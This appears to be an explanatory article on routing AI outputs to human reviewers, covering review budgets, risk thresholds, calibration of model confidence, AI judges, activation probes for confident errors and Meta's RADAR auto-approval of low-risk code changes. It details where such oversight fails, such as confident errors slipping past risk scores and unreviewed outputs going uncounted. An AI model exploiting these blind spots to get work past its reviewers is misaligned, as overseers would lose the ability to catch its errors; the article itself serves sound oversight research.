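# Routing AI outputs to human reviewers by risk, expertise and workload, and what it does to review time and quality

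## What a review-routing system does and how its effects are measured

A review-routing system is the set of rules and software an organisation uses to decide which of an AI system's outputs a person will check, who will check them, and in what order. An output is anything the AI produces that someone might want to look at before or soon after it takes effect, such as an answer to a customer, a change to a program, a flag on a scan or a post, or a command that an agent proposes to run. Routing exists because nobody can read every output. Leaving some unread saves time but lets some errors through, and the main question is how many errors are missed for the time saved.

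The shortage of reviewers is clearest in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company for 28 months, a period that included a drive to double its engineers' output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are code changes submitted for approval before they join the shared code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice the load, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The company was unusually keen to adopt AI and had no cap on its AI spending, so reviewers at other firms have probably been under less strain so far.

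Reviewers do seem to feel the added load, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 77.8% reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. The survey recruited partly among people who already review agents' code in public, so the figure doesn't describe the whole profession. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as the volume of code went up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks that number overstates the gain in productivity, but the extra code reaches reviewers whether or not it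 is productive. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, says code review became the constraint once Anthropic automated the writing of code, which he calls a bottleneck migration problem (Fortune, 2026).

### From production to release

A coding agent might submit pull requests all day. Automated tests run on each one, and an AI reviewer often comments on it too. The company then has to decide whether a person will also review it.

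Review-routing systems usually rely on a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an output is to be wrong or to cause harm. Outputs that score below a threshold get auto-approval, meaning that they go through without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a score at Meta, where the number of lines in a typical code change doubled within a year. The score's designers aim for results such as catching 60% of the changes that would cause an incident by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes, about six times as many as a random 10% would include. The other 40% would still be among the unflagged changes, and reviewers would still have to spot the problems in the flagged ones.

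The threshold depends on the review budget, which is the number of outputs or hours of work that reviewers can handle in a period. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each tier of risk. When work exceeds that load, it recommends slowing the process, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Without these steps, the same reviewers tend to approve work faster.

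The next decision is how thoroughly to review. A human approval can follow an hour of reading or take one click. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, which contain a comment written by a person, from silent approvals. At their company, substantive reviews fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while silent approvals held at around half. Some silent approvals surely follow a careful read of a change that had nothing wrong with it, but the logs don't show which ones. Still, a company that counts only whether a person reviewed each change would see the fall from 89% to 68% but miss that the share of those reviewed changes with a written comment also fell, from roughly 44% to 31%.

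The company can then send the change for review to whoever knows that part of the code best or to whoever has the shortest queue, and these are often different people.

Finally, the system decides where a change goes in the reviewer's queue and whether the change must wait for review before release. Meta releases some human-written changes immediately and has a colleague read them afterwards. Some bot-written changes go out after a set delay, during which a person can still reject them.

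People also do some of this routing by hand. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they postponed, passed on or rejected AI-written changes that arrived without a stated purpose, evidence of testing or a person willing to take responsibility for the result.

### Four quantities that all go by "review time"

The term "review time" is used for four different quantities, and a change that lowers one can raise another. Whether a routing system saved time therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

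| Quantity | What it measures | A way to lower it | What may rise as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active review time | Minutes a reviewer spends working on one output | Reviewers approve after a quicker look | Total reviewer hours, if volume grows faster than the minutes shrink |
| Total reviewer hours | Active review time summed over all reviewed outputs | Auto-approve the easy outputs | Average active review time on the outputs that remain |
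| Waiting time | Time in the queue before a reviewer starts | Give each output to whoever is free | Active review time, since that person may not know the subject |
| Turnaround time | Waiting time plus active review time, from submission to decision | Have two people split one output and work in parallel | Total reviewer hours, since both must read the background |

Published figures seldom match these definitions exactly. A study by He and colleagues split the life of a pull request into coding, pickup (from opening until the first human review) and review lead (from that first review until the change merges or closes). Pickup is close to waiting time. The study excluded bot responses when timing the first review, because a bot that replies within seconds would have made the wait look close to zero. Review lead is a poor measure of active review time because it includes hours when the author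 is rewriting or the reviewer is not working. At Meta, Adams and colleagues report "time to close", which runs from publication until the change closes, and "diff review wall time", which combines waiting and reviewing. Neither measures the minutes a person spent reading, so a manager can't use either to work out how many reviewer hours the company saved.

At He and colleagues' company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point in 2025, and that figure fell in early 2026. It fell because the company was sending far fewer changes to reviewers (about 21% of merged pull requests, down from a peak of 48%), and the changes that skipped the queue lowered the overall figure. Reviewers hadn't got faster. Among pull requests that got a substantive human review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026,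 above the 63 or so from before the surge.

Something similar may explain a disagreement about whether AI-written code gets through review faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. But when He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-labelled ones took about 22% longer overall. The adjusted comparison deserves more weight, since people may hand agents smaller and better-defined jobs, as the agent study suggests. A very short turnaround can also mean that nobody reviewed the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests which people wrote together with AI closed fastest in its open-source sample, and that most of them closed with no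 explicit review.

### A thousand outputs

If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week and reviewers spend an average of five minutes on each, review takes about 83 hours a week.

An organisation that reviews 1,000 AI outputs at five minutes each spends 83 hours on review. If it auto-approves 600 of them and the other 400 still take five minutes each, review time falls to 33 hours, a saving of 60%. But a decent risk score auto-approves the easy outputs and leaves reviewers with the hard ones, which take longer. If those take eight minutes each, reviewers still work 53 hours, and the saving is only 36%.

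Nobody slowed down between the two weeks. The 600 easy outputs had been taking three minutes each all along (600 × 3 + 400 × 8 = 5,000), so removing them could only ever free 30 hours. In general:

saving = share of outputs skipped × (average minutes on the skipped outputs ÷ average minutes on all outputs)

which here gives 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.36.

Turnaround is the time from submission to decision. Suppose it used to be ten hours for every output and still is for the hard 400, although a shorter queue would probably reduce it somewhat. The auto-approved outputs now take seconds. Average turnaround falls from ten hours to four, and the median falls to nearly zero because more than half of all outputs no longer wait for a reviewer. The company could therefore truthfully report that review time fell by 36% (total reviewer time), 60% (average turnaround) or almost 100% (median turnaround), or that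 it rose by 60% (reviewer time per reviewed output, from five minutes to eight).

### Counting the errors

Review quality has to be measured as well as speed. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 outputs contain an error, and reviewers who check every output find 40 of them. The share of errors caught is 80%. The other ten are escaped errors, which are wrong or harmful outputs that pass either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer missed the problem. The escaped-error rate is ten per 1,000 outputs, and it has to be calculated over all outputs, including those nobody reviewed.

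Suppose that with routing, the 400 outputs still sent to people contain 45 of the 50 errors, which would be a good result for a risk score. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, as before, which is 36. They miss nine, and another five are in the auto-approved outputs, so 14 errors get through instead of ten, and the share caught drops to 72%. To get back to ten, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 45, or 89%. They might, because they would be less tired, but they spend the same eight minutes on each hard output, so the improvement has to be demonstrated. Much of the dispute over routing is about whether reviewers' catch rate actually rises by those nine points.

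Reviewers also raise false alarms, rejecting or sending back sound outputs. Each false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and the author's. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the sound outputs they see, full review produces 19 false alarms and routing produces seven. A count of escaped errors leaves out this benefit of reviewing less.

A final measure weights each escaped error by its severity, such as the hours needed to repair it or the money at stake, and adds up the results. Suppose one of the ten errors that escaped under full review took 100 hours to repair and the other nine took an hour each, for a total of 109 hours. If the fourteen errors that escaped under routing took an hour each, routing would have let through more errors but done far less damage. With a different draw of errors, the comparison could reverse. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), on AI systems that classify administrative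 texts, weights errors by the dollars attached to each text. For AI research work, Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal to report defect rates and the time it takes to discover a defect separately for each level of severity. A severity-weighted total is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is also the noisiest because a few rare, severe errors can dominate it.

### Why fewer reviews turn up fewer errors

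The calculations above assume that the total number of errors, 50, is known. A real team knows only how many errors its reviewers found, so an organisation that auto-approved everything would log none. In the example, reviewers found 40 errors before routing and 36 after. Logged errors fell by 10%, which looks like an improvement, but escaped errors rose by 40% in the same week.

Statisticians have known about versions of this for decades. In medicine it is called verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious first test get the definitive one, the illnesses that the first test missed are never recorded, and the test looks better than it is. Machine-learning researchers call the problem selective labels, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces both lines of work, the medical one back to 1983. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under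 selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often can't fix the problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and financial auditing among the affected fields.

Checking flagged outputs shows a team how many of the flags were right, but not how many errors went unflagged. Counting those errors requires reading unflagged outputs, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) argues for AI-assigned labels in statistical studies. Researchers can avoid this by using data that already has a human answer for every item, which a working review team doesn't have. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses such data for labelling tasks, so it can report the true error rate alongside the checking effort saved.

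*Counting Under Disagreement* reports that in 3 of its 30 trial runs at the looser of two settings, the acceptance rule let every text through, leaving none for a person to read. The calculation treated the machine's labels on accepted texts as exact, so the margin of error around the final estimate shrank to zero even though those labels could still be wrong. The paper's remedy is to have people check a random sample of the accepted texts too.

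Teams without such a sample rely on errors that surface on their own. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the review stream. Because the team knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch, though only for outputs that reach a reviewer. Software companies mostly count reverts, which are changes that someone later undoes. At He and colleagues' company, the share of reverts fell slightly as human review decreased. The researchers take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many defects and the growing volume of changes dilutes the rate. A revert also depends on someone noticing that the code is wrong, and fewer people were reading it.

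## Scoring outputs to decide which ones a person should check

Routing by risk takes a risk score and a rule that turns the score into a decision. The rule is the easier part.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an output has probability p of being wrong, and an escaped error costs L. A review costs c, and reviewers catch a share k of the errors they see. If nobody reviews the output, the organisation expects to lose p × L. If someone does, the organisation pays c and still loses L whenever the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − k) × L. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

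p × k × L > c

or, written as a threshold, when p is greater than c ÷ (k × L).

If a review costs 2, an error costs 100 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold for review is a 2 ÷ (100 × 0.8), or 2.5%, chance of error. An output with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 10 without review and 4 with it. For an output with a 1% chance, the expected cost is 1 without review and 2.2 with it, so checking it loses money on average even though a reviewer would occasionally find an error. The threshold is low because errors cost so much more than reviews, and even an output that is 97% likely to be right is worth checking.

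Published versions of the rule often leave out the catch rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an AI agent with accurate probabilities minimises cost by passing a case to a person whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). In the example, that threshold is 98%, or a 2% chance of error, which matches the rule above with k set to 1. Their experiments treat recorded human decisions as the right answers, so the human is never counted as wrong. *Careful Judge* (2026), another routing study, explicitly assumes that people always supply the correct label.

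The difference between 2% and 2.5% is small, but the threshold rises to 5% if overloaded reviewers catch only 40% of errors. The catch rate also depends on how reviewers are managed. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the catch rate as a result of effort, and proposes paying reviewers a bonus for correcting mistakes that the organisation has planted in the AI's answers.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) gives a version of the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which subtracts the error rate that remains after human review from the confidence threshold. Lonkar wants organisations to record how often reviewers change something that was already correct. If reviewers in the example turned 2% of sound outputs into wrong ones, at the usual cost of 100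 each, the threshold would nearly double, to 4.9%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no figure for how often this happens.

Someone also has to estimate what an error costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI moderation of online content, calculates the cost of a review from review time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would expect to lose. It estimates that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. If reviewers caught every error, a review would then be worth its cost only when the AI's decision was more than 64% likely to be wrong. If they caught 80% of errors, that threshold would rise to 80%. However, the study's formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts one for each caught error, which counts the same loss twice and lowers the threshold to 32%. The formula also treats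 every error sent to a person as caught.

All of this assumes a calibrated score, meaning that about 5% of the outputs scored at 5% risk are wrong. When the threshold is low, small calibration errors matter. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the score shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. In the example, if a model understates its chance of error by 2.5 percentage points, every output with a true risk of up to 5% skips review, and an output at 5% costs 5 instead of 3.

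DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models estimate their own accuracy on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but in individual conditions the implied figure ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

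The same experiments give a reason not to let the model decide when to escalate. Some models proceeded without escalating when told their accuracy was barely above 50%, while others usually escalated even when told it was above 90%. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%.

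It seems better to ask the model for a probability and let ordinary code apply the penalties for errors. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested this with four AI code reviewers. All four gave probabilities that led to worse decisions when the prompt set a high penalty for errors than when it set equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, even though the code applied the same strict threshold in both cases. Even the better probabilities would save little time, because they let through at most 2.25% of the code changes at that threshold.

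### Ranking under a fixed budget

The threshold rule does not account for how many reviewers there are. If 400 of a week's 1,000 outputs exceed 2.5% risk and the team can handle only 200, it has to rank the outputs and review the top 200. If the last of those 200 has a 10% chance of being wrong, reviewing one more like it would prevent an expected loss of 8 at a cost of 2. A manager can use these figures to estimate roughly what another reviewer is worth.

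Ranking requires less of the scores than a threshold does because only their order matters. If a model doubles every risk estimate, the same 200 outputs still rank highest. Meta relies on this order when it flags the riskiest tenth of code changes.

The usual measure of how well a score orders outputs is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score can be inaccurate as a probability and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model attempt 100 open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10%. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.714, so a team with time to check only some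 of the attempts would have done better using them than picking at random.

A useful ranking puts many of the errors into a short queue. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that sends 21.7% of items to people. The basic model was right on only 39.7% of those items, against 68.0% of all items, so the queue held about 41% of the model's errors. A more expensive reasoning model was right on even fewer of the queued items, 33.8%, so at least that kind of extra computation was no substitute for a person there.

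Researchers often summarise a ranking by plotting accuracy against the share of outputs reviewed. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two collections of logical formulas, using simulated human review. The curve shows how well the ranking selects outputs with errors for review. Predicting the accuracy a real team would reach also requires measuring how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

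### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest way to score an output's risk is to prompt the model for a confidence rating, but this hardly works for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so most outputs get nearly the same score.

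Larger models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worst at 0.367. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with the true odds given as the confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so a company that upgrades to a more accurate model may get a less reliable risk score.

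Confidence scores can even rank answers in the wrong order. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, confidence either was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. This is one unusual task, and stated confidence was more useful in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which used two sets of exam-style questions. It was miscalibrated there too, but it still helped the researchers divide answers into groups and estimate overall accuracy from a limited number of human checks. A team would have to test the score on its own outputs to know which result to expect.

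Token probabilities can be used to score an output without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. A run of low probabilities means that the model could easily have written something else. These probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect, but they measure how predictable the text is rather than whether it is correct. A model that reads the wrong row of a table may give the wrong figure a very high probability.

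Bachar and colleagues trained a simple regression model to predict whether an AI's moderation decision was correct. It combined token probabilities, stated confidence and two extra answers that the AI could give instead of yes or no, one for unclear evidence and one for unclear policy. In their tests, the combination worked better than the individual scores. The extra answers also help show where a case should go, since a blurry video needs a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy needs someone to rewrite it. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence but made that confidence less accurate.

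### Disagreement between models

Another way to find likely errors is to produce several answers to the same question and send people the cases where the answers differ. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did this for clinical-trial data. Its system reads publications on trials in one type of prostate cancer and fills in 133 table columns for each, including treatment arms and side effects.

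Two AI agents extract every value separately. One receives the entire document, including page images, while the other receives only text from the pages its searches return. Both run on the same underlying model, so the design relies on their different inputs to keep them from making the same mistakes. A third agent decides the final value and cites a page, which a verifier rereads. The review queue contains the cells where the first two agents disagreed and any value the verifier couldn't reproduce.

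This queue contained 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. Correcting every wrong cell in it raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would have raised it to 93.00%. However, the search-based agent alone was slightly more accurate than the full system, and random review of its output would have raised accuracy to 93.47%. Compared with that figure, the queue's benefit was 1.75 percentage points, which is a fairer estimate.

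Ahuja and colleagues made that calculation without human reviewers. They assumed that a person would fix every wrong cell they saw, and used another AI model, Claude Opus 5, to score the values against clinicians' annotations. If reviewers caught only 80% of the errors they saw, accuracy would still be higher with the queue (about 94.5%) than with random review (about 92.7%). But only 27% of the queued cells were wrong, so a reviewer would see nearly three correct values for every wrong one, and might start approving them quickly.

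The other 60% of the errors were outside the queue. Adding the cells that both agents had left empty brought accuracy to 98.04%, but a person would then have to review 63.4% of the table. Reviewing disagreements finds the first large batch of errors with little effort, but finding the rest takes far more because agents that share a model make many of the same mistakes.

### A second model as judge

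An organisation can also have one model judge another's outputs. The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether this will help, because if 5% of outputs are wrong, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but finds no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* therefore describes judges by the share of wrong answers they flag and the share of right answers they flag by mistake. A judge's verdict is more useful when the gap between these two rates is wider.

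Automated checks can flag many correct values. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of their system that discarded any value the verifier couldn't reproduce, and 53% of the discarded values were correct, but the verifier had failed to find them on the page. The final system keeps such values and sends them to a person.

A judge may also give a definite verdict where none is justified. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges pairs of answers marked pass or fail on five criteria. The judges were instructed to declare the comparison undetermined if each answer was better on at least one criterion. Six openly available models, with reasoning switched off, still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. They made no mistakes when one answer was plainly better or the two were equal, so a company that tested its judge only on clear cases would have missed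 the problem.

With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Reasoning therefore fixes the failure to follow instructions, but many real rubrics have no rule for trade-offs. When Pan and colleagues gave the actual text to a reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, and left the trade-offs open, it chose without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. A routing system ought to send those cases to a person, but a confident verdict from the judge would keep them out of the queue.

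Judges have trouble with long technical documents as well. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts and concluded that the models could help write comments under human supervision but shouldn't score papers, screen them or check their figures. Prompts that told the models to verify claims helped somewhat. The test covered only one venue and one field.

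When an AI judge writes out its reasoning, a router can use that reasoning to score risk. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* describes a router that monitors the text as the judge produces it and brings in a person once the judge seems likely to disagree with a human label. In tests on labelling tasks, this approach improved accuracy for the same human budget. Stopping the judge early can also reduce computation.

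### Confident errors and what probes can find

The scores described so far all depend on text or probabilities that a model outputs, so they have trouble detecting confident errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats when asked again and gives with no outward sign of doubt.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common such errors are in financial question answering. The main test used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each question requires the model to find a few numbers and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change, so software can grade the result. Wang had three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answer each question, then sampled eight more answers and counted the original as confident if all eight matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the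 model.

Wang then tried to find these errors with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. Wang trained the probes on answers already graded as right or wrong. One version used activations from during the answer, and another used those from just before the model began to write. Wang compared the probes with token probabilities, the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer, and a classifier that combined these output-based scores.

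The table gives the share of errors that fall in the riskiest 20% of answers according to each score. The first number in each cell covers all errors and the second covers confident errors only.

| Score used to rank answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 37% / 23% | 36% / 7% | 32% / 22% |
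| Output-based scores combined | 38% / 25% | 38% / 11% | 38% / 22% |
| Probe before the answer | 38% / 38% | 33% / 30% | 39% / 34% |
| Probe during the answer | 45% / 40% | 38% / 26% | 44% / 33% |

The output-based scores found 7–25% of the confident errors, and the probes found 26–40%. Random choice would find 20%, so the output-based scores were barely better than chance for two of the models and much worse for Llama. The output-based scores filled the queue with answers that looked uncertain, which left less room for confident ones. Llama's probe found no more errors overall than the combined output scores, but more of the errors it found were confident ones.

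Probes did best on answers where the model had the right numbers but used the wrong operation or reversed the sign. Some of their performance may come from superficial features of the text. In a pilot, a probe on a network with random weights still reached an AUROC of about 0.63, which is the baseline for the 0.70 to 0.77 that probes on trained models reached on confident answers. The best output-based score reached 0.55 to 0.62.

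A company needs access to a model's internals to use a probe, which rules out most models it rents through an outside provider. Probes also didn't carry over well to new tasks. When Wang trained them on FinQA and tested them on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, or vice versa, they usually did worse than the output-based scores, so each new task would need its own graded examples. Wang didn't test larger models or free-text answers.

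The study had no human reviewers, and counted an error as caught if it was in the fifth of answers selected for review. By that measure, the best result on confident errors was 40%, so at least 60% of them would have gone out unread even with perfect reviewers. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors they read, the best result would fall to 32%. It could fall further, because an answer that shows no sign of doubt may also look right to the reviewer.

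### Why the riskiest output isn't always the best one to review

The threshold rule multiplies the probability of error by the catch rate and the cost of an error. A queue sorted by risk uses only the first of these, which is fine if errors are all equally serious and equally easy to fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that they aren't, and propose ranking outputs by

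review value = risk × correctability × impact ÷ review cost

Correctability is an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether the available evidence points to one clear correction. Suppose that, for each of two outputs, an error would mean a loss of 100 and a review would mean a loss of 2. The first output has a 30% chance of being wrong, and reviewers could fix such an error one time in ten. The second has a 10% chance of being wrong, and reviewers could fix the error nine times in ten. Sorting by risk puts the first output on top, although reviewing it prevents an expected loss of 3, compared with 9 for the second.

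The formula is close to the threshold rule with both sides divided by the cost of review, except that each output has its own correctability instead of sharing one catch rate. When reviews take different amounts of time, sorting by this ratio is a good approximation but may not fill the budget perfectly.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers based on public financial and scientific data. Half were correct, and the researchers had put errors in the other half. A reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Since 360 were wrong, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the errors unread. Ranking by risk left 60.5% and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so both were about as good as possible at finding errors.

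The two rankings selected different errors. The risk ranking selected about 43 errors that the test's rules counted as repairable, and the review-value ranking selected about 102. After repair, 88.1% of errors remained with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

That result depends heavily on the correctability and impact values that the researchers chose for each type of error. The table lists these values, and its last column comes from one run of the review-value ranking at the 20% budget.

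| Type of error | Correctability | Impact | Share left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise reported as a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Added claim without support | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Claim broader than the evidence | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Ranking by review value sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review and none of the overbroad claims, even though the researchers had rated an overbroad claim as twice as harmful. When they weighted the remaining errors by impact, this ranking left 66.8% of the total harm unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk alone. Raising the assumed correctability values by 0.2 was enough to erase its advantage in repairs.

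The repair measure also leaves out the benefit of blocking a bad answer that the reviewer can't fix, which in many workplaces would be most of the benefit of review. A content moderator doesn't need to repair a post, and a programmer can reject a code change without knowing how to rewrite it. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show which errors people would catch, fix or block. The basic argument still seems right, since a review that can't change the outcome has no benefit, however risky the output. Organisations lack a measured value for correctability, but they could get one by recording what their reviewers do with each type of error.

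*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a paper's peer review most need a human. The study used up to 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference and split each evaluation into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Its rule prioritises human review of aspects where the AI's score leaves a lot of uncertainty about what a human would say, and where the human's view helps predict the paper's final score. Predictions that used human judgments on three well-chosen aspects had an average error within 0.013 points of predictions that used human judgments on all ten.

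Choosing the aspects on which the AI and humans disagreed most worked much less well. If an AI always rates clarity one point too high, a formula can subtract the point, and asking a person adds little. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews instead of asking live reviewers, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice. Their rule also chose the same aspects for every paper in this data, so a conference could have listed those aspects on the review form instead of routing case by case.

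## Letting low-risk code changes skip human review at Meta

Meta's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses a risk score to decide which code changes can join the company's shared code without a person reading them first. A "diff" is Meta's word for a code change submitted for approval. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, explain RADAR's rules and report results for more than half a million changes. Those changes rarely caused trouble, but RADAR picks changes that already look low-risk, so the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

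Meta built RADAR because code was arriving faster than people could review it. The typical change doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If both trends applied to the same changes, each developer would be producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

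### The Diff Risk Score

RADAR relies on the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault that affects users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta developed it. Experts at the company trace each incident to its cause, so the researchers had a reliable record of which changes had caused incidents. They trained several models on that record. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, with about a dozen inputs such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. Another was a language model fine-tuned to output a 1 for changes that caused incidents and a 0 for changes that didn't. The probability it assigns to the 1 is the risk score.

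Only 305 of about 181,000 changes in the test data (0.17%) caused incidents. Because incidents are so rare, the researchers resampled the training data until one change in six had caused one, which gave the models enough examples. The raw scores therefore probably overstate the risk by a lot. RADAR avoids this problem by using percentiles. A P20 threshold lets through the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores, whatever those scores are.

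| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the logistic regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of incidents, well above the 42.3% here. The model may have improved since, but they don't say whether it reaches 60% in practice.

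Meta first used risk models during code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when a company stops most code changes to avoid outages. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, compared a model with the older method, a list of sensitive files chosen by experts. On past data, the list would have held back 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused incidents. A risk model that held back the same number of changes would have stopped 60.8% of those that caused incidents.

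During one winter freeze, the model held back only 16% of changes. Developers merged 42% more changes into the shared code than the winter before, and outages fell by 52%. This suggests that the model can separate risky changes from safe ones, though other things may have changed between the two winters. It doesn't show that the safe ones can skip review, because peer review was still a normal step before release. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, also explores using risk scores to avoid long freezes.

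By August 2025, Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools. One use is to give the riskiest 5% of changes an extra reviewer. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in randomised trials in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. RADAR uses low risk scores to decide which changes need no reviewer.

### From submission to landing

RADAR first checks whether a person or a bot wrote the change, and if it was a bot, which kind.

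Some bots are codemods, programs that make the same type of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve the codemod once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. A codemod that uses a language model can produce different code each time, so each of its changes needs its own check.

Other bot-written changes come from RACER, Meta's tool for handing routine coding jobs to an AI agent. Each type of job has its own set of instructions, called a runbook. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, with few reverts and few rejections by reviewers. It must also have landed enough changes for that record to be reliable. Each runbook is capped at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which limits the damage if it starts to fail. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents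 or that touch sensitive areas.

RADAR then excludes certain kinds of code, including open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law, regardless of who wrote it. The remaining changes must meet a risk threshold that depends on their source.

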